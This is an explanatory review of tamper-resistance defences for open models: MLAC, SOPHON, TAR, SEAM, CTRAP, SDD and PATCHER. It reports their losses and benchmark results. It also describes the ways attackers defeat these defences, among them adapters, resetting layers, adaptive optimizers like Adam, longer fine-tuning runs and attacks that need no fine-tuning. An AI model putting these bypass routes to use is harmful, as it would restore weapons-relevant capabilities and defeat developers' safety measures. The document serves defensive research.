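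*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out what such a defence must achieve, describes the Stanford work as a proof of concept for classification only. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of an even simpler case, in which the attacker trains a linear classifier on fixed features from a linear extractor.

### Two hundred biographies from one collection

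The attacker's biographies came from the same collection as MLAC's training data, with the same style and length and labels produced by the same pronoun rule. A real attacker would probably use text from another source. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes generalization within a domain from generalization across domains, and the experiment tested only the first. Mitchell and colleagues conceded this when they listed related datasets as future work.

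The limit of 200 examples was artificial for this task. An attacker could take any large collection of third-person text, label it by its pronouns as the dataset's creators did, remove the pronouns and train on the result. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that with that much data, blocking can at best slow the attack. Examples of other harms may be much harder to find, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this scarcity would hinder an attacker.

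### Attacks that add new weights

The attacker's search covered many settings, but only for ordinary fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues named adapters and prefix tuning as methods for future tests. An adapter is a small new layer that the attacker inserts into the network and trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. Prefix tuning also leaves those weights unchanged, and trains additional vectors that the network processes ahead of the input. In both methods, gradient descent adjusts parameters that didn't exist during MLAC's simulated attacks.

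The earlier flat-ground example shows why this could matter. Its output was wuv, where the new head weight w started at 1 and the two feature weights, u and v, started at 0.01. Sixteen steps at a learning rate of 0.1 lowered the loss only from 0.5 to 0.498. If the attacker adds an adapter weight a, which starts at zero and carries the input past the blocked features, the output becomes w(uv + a). Training a alone for the same sixteen steps lowers the loss to 0.017 and leaves u and v unchanged. A real adapter could bypass blocked features this way only if the layers before it still passed on the relevant information.

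An attacker could also try to get around self-destruction by resetting layers, which the Stanford group acknowledged but did not test. BERT-tiny would have been a poor model for that test because it has only two layers. Turc and colleagues found that on one language task, BERT-tiny's pretrained token embeddings accounted for 5 per cent of what it gained from pretraining. Nearly all the rest came from those two layers, so resetting either could lose much of the gain. In a model with dozens of layers, an attacker could probably reset one and lose much less.

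Casper and colleagues list other ways to alter a model, such as deleting some of its weights, rounding them or merging them with another model's. They also note that defences trained against simulated tampering have each used only a narrow class of attacks, so other defences share this gap with the Stanford work. Broader tests now exist, such as *TamperBench* (2026), which applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight language models and also measures how useful the models remain for harmless work.

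### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

People often download an open-weight model to fine-tune it for a task its developer never considered. Besides gender, the experiment tested only the profession task, which was part of MLAC's training. If MLAC had made BERT-tiny hard to train on anything new, the gender results would have looked the same. To tell whether MLAC blocked only gender prediction or new tasks in general, the experiment would have needed a third task that played no part in MLAC, such as detecting whether a biography mentions a university. Mitchell and colleagues said they had not tested this.

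*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls this property trainability and mistakenly credits the Stanford experiment with showing it. But it gives a good reason to care about trainability: ordinary users will also want to remove a defence that interferes with harmless fine-tuning.

The same paper demonstrates the problem on a small scale with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which it trained to have a high loss on harmful answers, without an inner loop. The model then resisted 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning, and its writing broke down into strings of unconnected words. It also failed to learn the harmless task of turning descriptions of video games into structured data. This shows that resistance to one kind of training can come with resistance to others, but it doesn't show that MLAC has the same fault, because the model wasn't trained with MLAC.

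### A random network is a different standard for a large model

The blocked BERT-tiny had to lose an advantage of at most 25 percentage points to be no more useful to an attacker than random weights. Pretraining gives a large model a much bigger advantage to lose.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how this advantage grows. They pretrained networks of many sizes on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and worked out how much additional Python a random network of the same size would have needed to do as well. When fine-tuning data was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

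D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, D_T is the number of additional characters that pretraining was worth, and N is the number of weights, excluding those that represent tokens and their positions. For a network of 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, pretraining was worth about a thousand times as many.

By the formula, pretraining is worth 2.4 times as much each time the network becomes ten times larger, if the amount of fine-tuning data stays fixed. The table applies this to several network sizes, starting with BERT-tiny, whose two layers have roughly 0.4 million weights.

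| Weights (N) | Data that pretraining is worth, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1 |
| 40 million | 6 |
| 8 billion | 43 |
| 175 billion (the size of GPT-3) | 139 |

These figures are rough. Hernandez and colleagues trained nothing close to the size of GPT-3, and they were unsure whether the formula would hold for labelled tasks such as classification. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) notes that their work covered transfer only from English to Python. The direction of the trend is more reliable. With a small, fixed amount of Python, random networks stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained ones continued to improve. Turc and colleagues saw a similar pattern in BERT models on a sentiment task, where random networks gained little from additional weights. So as models grow, the standard for a successful block stays about the same, but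 the block has to reduce the model's performance by more to meet it.

A small model can meet the standard without any defence. When Hernandez and colleagues trained on plenty of Python code, their smallest pretrained networks ended up worse than randomly initialised ones, perhaps because pretraining had made their weights too hard to adjust. The biography experiment used very little data, so this effect probably doesn't explain its result.

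Performing no better than a random network may be the wrong standard for a model that writes. A random network with billions of weights learns almost no English from 200 examples. To meet that standard, a blocked model would have to lose the ability to write grammatically when fine-tuned on the harmful topic, yet keep it when fine-tuned on anything else. A more sensible comparison would be a model of the same size whose developer had removed the harmful material before pretraining. It would write well but lack the dangerous knowledge. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests another standard: after as many training steps as the attacker can run, the model should be no more harmful than it was before the attack.

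### The attacker can use another open model

Few attackers would start from random weights if they could download a different pretrained model. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson and colleagues argue that access controls achieve little if a comparable model is freely available elsewhere, but the same objection applies equally to blocking.

In the earlier dissident detector example, an attacker reached 60 per cent accuracy from random weights and 80 per cent from the newly released model. Suppose another open model would have given 76 per cent. The new release then adds 4 percentage points to the attacker's accuracy rather than 20. A block that lowers the new model's accuracy to 76 per cent removes that advantage. Lowering it further to 60 per cent achieves nothing more, because the attacker would use the other model.

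So a block can fall well short of the random-weights standard and still provide its full benefit, but that benefit may be small. BERT-tiny was already public when the Stanford group blocked it, so anyone who wanted a gender classifier could have used the original. Blocking is most valuable for a model more capable than every other open one, and only until someone releases an equally capable model without a block. Other developers show little sign of adopting blocks. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

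### Accuracy is not cost

Mitchell and colleagues present blocking as a way to increase the resources that misuse requires, not to prevent it entirely, but they did not measure how much computing an attacker saves by starting from a pretrained model.

The accuracy results can't replace that measurement, because the saving depends heavily on how much data the attacker has. Hernandez and colleagues found that with 300 million characters of Python, pretrained networks did better than randomly initialized ones for the same amount of fine-tuning computation. With about thirty times as much data, the two kinds of network had similar best results for a given amount of computation. So even if a block removed the whole accuracy advantage for an attacker with 200 examples, we could still know little about its effect on an attacker with two million.

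Later researchers have studied the speed of harmful fine-tuning directly. One approach raises the condition number of the harmful loss, the ratio of its strongest curvature to its weakest. A high ratio slows gradient descent because a learning rate small enough for the most curved direction makes little progress in the flattest. But *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) finds that the harmful loss can still fall quickly if its slope is steep near the released weights, so the slope there has to be low as well.

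Even a large increase in the number of fine-tuning steps may cost an attacker little. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps on a modern open model may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In the Stanford experiment, one attacker's search could use at most 50,000 steps, a sixteenth of the number of simulated steps used to produce the block. A determined attacker could have run a much longer search.

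### Naming the harm in advance

A large model has an open-ended list of harmful uses, and MLAC needs data for each one it blocks. The experiment doesn't show whether MLAC can block several harmful uses in one model, or whether blocking one use also makes it harder to train the model for a related one. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats the second question as open. For instance, a developer might block the writing of toxic comments and then face an attacker who trains the model to answer dangerous questions.

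Data such as examples of fraud is hard to find, and a good collection would help a fraudster if it leaked. The same paper suggests keeping such datasets private, or doing research on harmless tasks that imitate dangerous ones. People also disagree about what is harmful. A researcher who wants to know whether a hiring tool treats women unfairly may need the same classifier that MLAC was blocking.

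The Stanford group answers that naming harms in advance resembles red teaming, and that blocking should be one layer of protection among several. This is a fair defence of blocking a few well-understood dangers, such as the design of nerve agents, but it works less well for harms nobody has thought of. A red team can keep testing an online service after its launch, and the company can fix what the team finds, but no developer can add a block to weights that people have already downloaded.

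### Two hypotheses for larger models

The experiment best supports the idea that simulating fine-tuning matters. We can expect this because an attacker can change the model's features, which is true whatever the model's size. To test this on a larger model, researchers could train one version with an inner loop and one without, give both the same amount of harmful data, and run the same attacks on each.

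It is less certain that short simulated attacks protect against much longer real ones. The longest attacks on BERT-tiny repeated the same 200 or fewer biographies, whereas an attacker with new examples in every batch would still be learning at step 1,000. A more demanding test would use more examples as well as more steps, and record when the model first became useful for the harmful task.

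## What happened when the method was applied to larger models?

In 2024, two research groups applied simulated fine-tuning to models much larger than BERT-tiny. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang et al., 2024) used it on image models with up to 54 million weights. The paper builds on MAML and doesn't cite the Stanford work, although its method closely resembles MLAC. A second group then adapted both methods to a language model with 8 billion weights, about 1,800 times as many as BERT-tiny, but neither adaptation worked well.

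### How SOPHON alternates its two goals

SOPHON has the same aim as MLAC, though Deng and colleagues call the harmful task the "restricted task". MLAC combines the losses on the harmful and desired tasks in one update to the feature extractor, whereas SOPHON alternates between separate updates for each task.

In the suppression phase, the program fine-tunes copies of the network on restricted images for 50 steps. It tests each copy on other restricted images after every step and changes the original weights so that the copies do worse. In the reinforcement phase, it trains the network normally on its original task. The default run repeated the two phases 800 times.

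MLAC trains the simulated attacker's head and learning rate, whereas SOPHON draws its attackers at random, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and batches of 50 to 250 images. Some attackers keep the whole network, while others replace the final layer with random weights, as most people do when they fine-tune for a new task. SOPHON also drops the second derivatives to save computation, as first-order MAML does.

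### A loss that fades as the attack fails

Deng and colleagues tried raising the cross-entropy loss on the restricted task directly, and training often broke down. The loss jumped abruptly in some runs and stopped being a valid number in others.

They traced the problem to the slope of the loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to that label's logit is p − 1. In ordinary training, p approaches 1 and the slope approaches 0, so training settles down. When the aim is to raise the loss, p approaches 0 and the size of the slope approaches 1. The slope is therefore steepest when the network is already failing, and training doesn't settle.

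They designed two replacement losses for classifiers, both to be minimized during training. Inverse cross-entropy is −ln(1 − p), and its slope is p. The other loss measures how far the network's answers are from a uniform distribution, in which each of C labels has probability 1/C. Its slope is p − 1/C. The table gives the size of each slope for a task with ten labels.

| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Inverse cross-entropy | Distance from uniform |
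|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Deng and colleagues used the two new losses in more than 200 runs and saw no instability.

One replacement, inverse cross-entropy, needs labels and suppresses only the task they define, so a developer could use it to stop a network from classifying faces by race and still let it classify them by other traits. The other, the uniform loss, needs only the images and suppresses every classification task on them. But inverse cross-entropy still rewards a network for ruling out the correct answer. With two labels, it would therefore favour the flipped labels that MLAC's calibration is meant to prevent, whereas the uniform loss favours answers that contain no information.

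Deng and colleagues also made a diffusion model resist fine-tuning on restricted images. A diffusion model creates images by removing noise in stages, and it trains by predicting the noise in a picture. Raising its usual loss, the squared error of that prediction, caused similar failures, so they instead trained it to predict zero noise on restricted images, which leaves the noise in place.

### Results on images

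In the main experiment, the network's original task was to sort photographs into ten easy classes, and the restricted task was CIFAR-10, on which guessing would score 10 per cent. The attacker had half of CIFAR-10's training images and fine-tuned for 5,000 steps, a hundred times as many as each inner loop had simulated.

| Starting weights | Original task, before the attack | CIFAR-10, all layers trained | CIFAR-10, new head and all layers trained | CIFAR-10, new head only |
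|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 62.7% | – | – |
| Ordinary pretrained | 99.6% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

In these tests, fine-tuning completely undid the block created by non-transferable learning, which answered a question the earlier work had left open. SOPHON's block held against all three versions of fine-tuning.

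On four other image collections, the blocked networks scored between 8.8 and 19.6 per cent. These scores overstate the protection, because an attacker can always train from random weights instead. On handwritten digits, for example, the blocked network scored 11.8 per cent, but one trained from random weights scored 98.4 and the ordinary pretrained one 99.0. Blocking could therefore lower that attacker's score by at most 0.6 percentage points.

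For the diffusion model, the restricted task was generating celebrity faces. An ordinary pretrained model had an error of 0.457 after one pass through the faces, and a random network reached 0.479 after twenty. The blocked model began at 0.990 and was still at 0.705 after twenty passes. Its error on its original images rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

Deng and colleagues suggest that larger networks may be better able to meet both goals, but their evidence is thin. They blocked five kinds of network with between 9.6 and 53.9 million weights, and all of them lost a similar amount of accuracy on the original task, between 3.4 and 4.2 percentage points.

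### Adaptive optimizers got through

The attacks in the table used gradient descent with momentum, which carries some of each step over into the next. Deng and colleagues also tried Adam and another adaptive optimizer, Adadelta. After 5,000 steps, these attacks had reached accuracies of 50.2 and 56.4 per cent, which were still rising, so the researchers extended the attacks to 12,500 steps.

| Optimizer | Random weights, 5,000 steps | SOPHON, 5,000 steps | SOPHON, 12,500 steps | Ordinary pretrained, 5,000 steps |
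|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 63.5% | 50.2% | 75.6% | 89.9% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 56.4% | 78.8% | 87.3% |

By the end, the attacker had recovered roughly half of the advantage of pretraining. Deng and colleagues count any score above that of a random network as a partial success for the attacker. They point out that this recovery took about ten times as much training as starting from scratch, but a hobbyist could easily run 12,500 steps on a network of this size.

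SOPHON had simulated Adam in every inner loop, so an unfamiliar optimizer can't explain the failure. It looks more like fine-tuning slowly escaped a region where the loss was nearly flat. In the earlier example with two feature weights of 0.01, sixteen steps of plain gradient descent barely moved the weights. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so at the same learning rate of 0.1, its first step would take both weights from 0.01 to 0.11. A defense that depends on small gradients therefore offers little protection against an optimizer like Adam, which compensates for them.

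SOPHON supports the idea of simulating fine-tuning, using networks about twelve times the size of BERT-tiny and giving the attacker far more data. It also shows that a block's apparent strength depends heavily on the attack. Deng and colleagues left language models to future work.

### MLAC on an 8-billion-weight language model

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested an adaptation of MLAC on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They called it MLAC-AR, for "autoregressive", because the model writes text one token at a time, based on the tokens before it. They compared their own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), with MLAC-AR and with SOPHON-AR, their adaptation of SOPHON.

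TAR first scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text. It then simulates 64-step fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that, after an attack, the model's predictions on hazardous text are as uncertain as possible. A separate loss preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text.

The harmful task was to regain expert knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security that could help someone build a weapon. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which cover closely related knowledge that is not directly dangerous. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, excluding the subjects closest to the blocked one. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

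The attacks were much heavier than those on BERT-tiny. The tests used 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects, with different optimizers, learning rates, batch sizes and training texts. Each attack ran for 500 steps, usually with 64 passages of text per step. Two attacks in each set used adapters, which the Stanford group had not tried.

MLAC's objective had to be changed for larger models. When Tamirisa and colleagues negated the cross-entropy of the attacker's predictions, training diverged under a variety of settings, much as it had for Deng and colleagues on images. Tamirisa's group then clamped the loss at the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the limit was about 11.76, the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability.

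In the table, the scores after the attack are averages over all the attacks on that subject.

| Subject | Model | General accuracy | Hazardous knowledge before attack | Hazardous knowledge after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | MLAC-AR | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
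| | MLAC-AR | 47.8% | 29.9% | 33.6% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 23.3% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | MLAC-AR | 36.0% | 26.6% | 35.1% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 24.4% | 24.6% | 30.4% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

### Blocking or general damage?

After the attacks, MLAC-AR scored 11 to 20 percentage points lower than the undefended model on hazardous questions. This gap could reflect partial resistance to the attacks or a loss of general ability, which would also lower scores on hazardous questions. In the most extreme case, SOPHON-AR resisted the biology and chemistry attacks almost perfectly, but it was no longer a useful model because it answered general questions no better than chance.

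A rough way to separate the two effects is to compare how much of the undefended model's advantage over chance each defended model kept. On general questions in the biosecurity test, for instance, the undefended model scores 42.3 points above chance and MLAC-AR scores 24.1 points above chance, or 57 per cent as much. A selective block would keep most of the advantage on general questions and little of the advantage on hazardous ones.

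| Subject | MLAC-AR: general | MLAC-AR: hazardous, after attack | TAR: general | TAR: hazardous, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 57% | 56% | 70% | 22% |
| Chemistry | 53% | 38% | 73% | 9% |
| Cybersecurity | 25% | 47% | 83% | 17% |

By this measure, MLAC-AR had no selective effect on biosecurity after the attacker fine-tuned it. In cybersecurity, it lost a larger share of its general knowledge than of the cybersecurity knowledge it was meant to lose. It showed some selective blocking only in chemistry, where it also lost almost half of its general advantage. The measure is crude because the general scores come from before the attack and test scores don't rise in proportion to knowledge.

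MLAC-AR resisted attacks somewhat better than LLMU, a simpler unlearning method that involves no simulated attacks. Attacks brought LLMU's scores on hazardous knowledge back to 61.3 per cent in biosecurity, 44.3 in chemistry and 41.3 in cybersecurity, while MLAC-AR's scores ended 6 to 11 points lower. However, LLMU kept general accuracy at 65 to 67 per cent, and MLAC-AR's was 16 to 30 points below that, a loss few developers would accept.

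Part of the damage may come from the task. In the biography experiment, gender and profession had separate labels and heads. A language model uses the same final layer for everything, and a passage about a dangerous virus consists mostly of ordinary words. An objective that makes every token of the passage improbable also penalises the model for predicting "the" and "of" correctly. Inverse cross-entropy has this drawback too, which may be one reason it worked for ten image classes and failed here.

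### The loss rose only at the start of the attack

To find the reason, Tamirisa and colleagues trained with TAR's procedure and changed only the loss. With clamped cross-entropy, the outer loop produced weights that made the attacker's loss very high for about the first inner step, but the loss then fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of the attack. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps.

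This is similar to the weakness of averaging described earlier. An early spike gives the developer a good score, but the attacker only needs to continue training to get past it.

The clamp is set at 11.76, the same value as the ceiling that calibration would give for 128,256 labels. A clamped loss reaches this value as soon as the correct token's probability falls to one in 128,256, even if the model confidently predicts a single wrong token, whereas a calibrated loss nears its ceiling only when the model's answers contain little that a linear correction could use.

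The slope that Deng and colleagues criticised is still present below the clamp. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01 early in the simulated attack and 0.6 near its end. The slopes are then 0.99 and 0.40, so the outer loop is pushed more than twice as hard early on, when the attack is already failing. This would favour an early spike, though Tamirisa and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

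The size of the limit on the harmful loss also matters. In the biography experiment, the limit was ln 2, or 0.693, so raising the harmful loss could offset only a small increase in the loss on the desired task. If a language model's loss on hazardous text starts at 2, raising it to the clamp improves the objective by almost 10. With equal weights on the two losses, as in the original algorithm, that improvement would outweigh an increase in the loss on ordinary text large enough to ruin the model.

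### Longer inner loops helped again

The Stanford group's most persuasive finding was that blocking improved with more inner steps. Tamirisa and colleagues found the same with TAR. They trained versions with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps with biology texts not used in the defence. The longer the inner loop, the higher the attacker's loss stayed and the longer it took to drop.

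TAR's results also come close to showing whether simulated attacks matter in a large model. Its first stage, which had no simulated attacks, reduced hazardous biology knowledge to 27.3 per cent, but fine-tuning restored it to 61.6. After the second stage, which added simulated attacks, hazardous knowledge was 35.2 per cent following fine-tuning, and general accuracy had fallen from 59.7 to 54.7. The second stage also involved more training, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a 26-point difference is hard to explain by extra training alone.

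Of the models in these experiments, a version that skipped the first stage came closest to "self-destructing". Its score on the hazardous questions fell from 47.3 per cent before the attacks to 35.5 per cent after them, so fine-tuning on hazardous material made it worse at the subject.

These results are for TAR, which uses a different loss from MLAC, so they support simulated fine-tuning in general more than they support MLAC in particular. They also depend on the attack. Across five repeats with the training texts in different orders, TAR's resistance was steady for 500 steps and variable after that. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying too heavily on defences of this kind.

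### How fair was the test?

Tamirisa and colleagues built MLAC-AR to compare with their own method, so they had less reason to perfect it. They did improve it by adding the clamp, without which it performed worse. But the appendix's one-paragraph description of MLAC-AR leaves out much of what made the original distinctive.

The original simulated attacker had a trained head and a trained learning rate, but neither appears in the appendix. A separate head is awkward in a model whose final layer already predicts every token. Calibration is also awkward, because a full correction matrix would need 128,256 rows and columns, or 16.4 billion entries, twice as many as the model has weights.

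It is also unclear whether MLAC-AR used second derivatives. A full meta-gradient requires storing the model's weights at each step of the inner loop. For 64 steps of an 8-billion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, that would take about a terabyte. The group trained TAR on eight graphics cards with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so MLAC-AR probably used either a first-order approximation or a shorter inner loop.

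Two other differences could have put MLAC-AR at a disadvantage. TAR starts from a model that has already been through the scrambling stage, and nothing in the appendix indicates that MLAC-AR did. After releasing the first version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues also found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of hazardous text. They cleaned the data and retrained TAR, but they don't mention retraining MLAC-AR.

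Each row of the table also shows only one compromise between safety and usefulness. TAR's own results changed substantially with the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. At a weight of 1, it kept 62.5 per cent general accuracy and ended at 39.9 per cent on hazardous biology. At a weight of 4, those figures were 54.7 and 35.2 per cent. A gentler setting might have made MLAC-AR more usable, perhaps with weaker protection.

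The table is good evidence that a straightforward adaptation of MLAC fails on a large language model, but weaker evidence that every faithful version would. The problem with negated cross-entropy is better established, because two groups found it independently, using different kinds of model and different data.

No other published work seems to have tested MLAC on a model that generates text. *TamperBench* includes five defended versions of the same Llama model, including one that uses TAR but none that use MLAC or SOPHON. The Stanford group's concept has lasted better than its algorithm, and *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) credits the group with introducing the concept.

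## How do later self-destructing language models differ, and how well do they hold?

MLAC is supposed to keep a model bad at one harmful task, even after fine-tuning, and good at its desired task. Several newer methods for language models, also called "self-destructing", go further by arranging the weights so that training the model on harmful examples also ruins its general abilities. If this works, the attacker ends up with a model that writes nonsense.

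The main example is SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) describe in *Self-Destructive Language Models* as the first self-destructive mechanism, to their knowledge, that effectively counteracts harmful fine-tuning of large language models. The claim is reasonable in the newer sense of "self-destructive", in which the whole model collapses, because MLAC never aimed for that. In the older sense, MLAC-AR was already an attempt at a self-destructing language model, though a poor one. Wang and colleagues did not test MLAC because they regard TAR as its improved version.

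Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort fifteen defences by how each is meant to counter an attack. Anchoring defences try to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it, but are meant to damage its general ability in the process. The paper classes MLAC as an anchoring defence, even though MLAC gave self-destructing models their name.

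An attacker who faces SEAM has to find fine-tuning strong enough to remove the model's refusals but weak enough to leave it useful. Wang and colleagues report that a ruined model is extremely hard to repair, but a failed attempt ruins only one copy, so the attacker can go back to the original file and try other settings.

### How SEAM sets its trap

SEAM protects a chat model's refusals. It needs harmful prompts with harmful answers, the same prompts with refusals, and ordinary, harmless conversations.

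Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on the harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on the harmless conversations. A step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_a. If the step is small, it changes the loss on harmless text by about

−η (g_a · g_b)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and the harmful step then improves the model's harmless writing too. When they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the same step makes harmless writing worse. SEAM trains the weights towards the second situation by minimising the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed:

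L_sd(θ) = cos(g_a, g_b)

Suppose both gradients have length 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. One harmful step then lowers the harmless loss by about 0.08 if the cosine between them is 0.8, and raises it by the same amount if the cosine is −0.8.

Two more terms complete the objective:

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α L_up(θ) + β L_sd(θ)

The unlearning term, L_ul, rewards a high loss on harmful answers. The attacker then needs more steps to bring that loss down, and the extra steps do more damage. SEAM subtracts the harmful loss from its objective, as MLAC-AR did with some trouble, but takes the logarithm first. Raising the loss from 1 to 2 therefore gives the same reward as raising it from 10 to 20, which weakens the incentive to increase it without limit. The utility term, L_up, trains the model to refuse the harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

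SEAM has no inner loop. It uses only the gradients at the released weights, whereas MLAC simulates several steps of an attack. SEAM still needs second derivatives, because lowering the cosine between the gradients requires knowing how each gradient changes with the weights. It estimates this change by computing each gradient at the current weights and again a short distance away, then dividing the difference by the distance. A shorter distance reduces the theoretical error, but rounding errors dominate if it is too short. In the experiments, distances of 0.000001 and of 0.01 or more gave worse results than 0.001.

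Training is short, at 500 steps with eight examples per batch. The self-destructive term makes it take about three times as long as with the other two terms alone.

### How SEAM did in its own tests

Wang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as their main model and also tried four others with 3 to 8 billion weights. SEAM barely affected ordinary use, lowering the average score on four general tests from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. The researchers also fine-tuned the defended model on four harmless tasks, a check that the BERT-tiny experiment lacked. It scored within 1.5 points of the undefended model on three tasks and 3.3 points better on the fourth.

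The main attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps, at learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0002. At the higher rates, harmfulness rose sharply under most of the other defences in the comparison, while general ability stayed intact. SEAM kept harmfulness lowest throughout, and at the highest rate its general-ability score dropped below 30 per cent, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. When Wang and colleagues removed the self-destructive term, general ability survived the attacks, so that term seems to cause the collapse.

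In a harder test, SEAM was trained on seven of the dataset's fourteen harm categories and attacked with examples from the other seven. Harmfulness here is the average score, as a percentage, that a separate classifier gave the model's answers.

| Learning rate of the attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general score | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
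| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10 and its general score is above 30, and they report that none of the attacks in their main set achieved this. By the same rule, the gentlest attack in the table narrowly succeeded, at a learning rate too low to trigger much self-destruction, though the undefended model was more than twice as harmful. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the model stayed both harmless and useful, which is better evidence for SEAM.

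SEAM also protected the model when only a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 76.6, while the SEAM model's reached 9.5. The SEAM model had a general score of 50.8, so it resisted the attack without destroying itself.

Mixed data tests the trap by adding harmless examples, which pull the weights back towards good writing. Suppose the harmful and harmless gradients both have length 1 and the attacker follows their sum. One small step with learning rate η then lowers each loss by about η(1 + c), where c is the cosine between the gradients. At a cosine of −0.8, both losses still fall, at a fifth of the speed they would if the gradients were at right angles. Only a cosine of −1 stops this progress entirely. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM also withstood an attack whose loss included a harmless task, but they leave to future research attacks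 designed more carefully to preserve the model's abilities. They also say that very large models are untested.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked SEAM and TAR models without fine-tuning them. The rate of harmful answers, which had mostly been below 10 per cent, rose to between 16 and 96 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar brittleness in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. SEAM was not built to stop these attacks, but they are a serious gap for an open-weight model, because the knowledge that the refusals withhold is still in the weights.

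### Two other traps

CTRAP and SDD, both from 2025, aim for the same kind of collapse in different ways. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. This shortens MLAC's inner loop to a single step and makes general collapse the outer goal. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. An attacker has to undo that behavior, which the developers hope will damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

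### PATCHER simulates longer attacks

PATCHER goes back to the longer inner loop. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces it as a defence against full-parameter fine-tuning, in which the attacker changes every weight instead of training a small adapter. Simulating such attacks takes a lot of compute. MLAC ran a new attack for every update to the model, so lengthening each attack increased the compute needed for every update.

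PATCHER runs one long attack and then uses its result many times. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference, δ, is the attack vector. In the defence stage, it updates the model 1,000 times to lower this loss:

L_def(θ) = α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, and α is 0.5. The first term trains the model to answer safely after the attack vector has shifted the weights, and the second trains it to answer safely before the shift. PATCHER then computes a new attack vector and repeats the cycle, for a total of fifteen cycles. These include 15,000 defensive updates and 4,500 simulated attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for each update would have taken 4.5 million steps.

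Unlike MLAC's, PATCHER's outer objective minimises the loss on safe answers. This loss can't go below zero, so PATCHER avoids the runaway losses that came from maximising cross-entropy. During the simulated attacks, the loss on harmful answers was also higher than in a model with ordinary safety fine-tuning, although the objective didn't reward this.

PATCHER also treats δ as a constant when it computes the gradient, which is the shortcut of first-order MAML. The paper gives an upper limit on the resulting error, relative to the size of the true meta-gradient:

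η (M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)) + smaller terms

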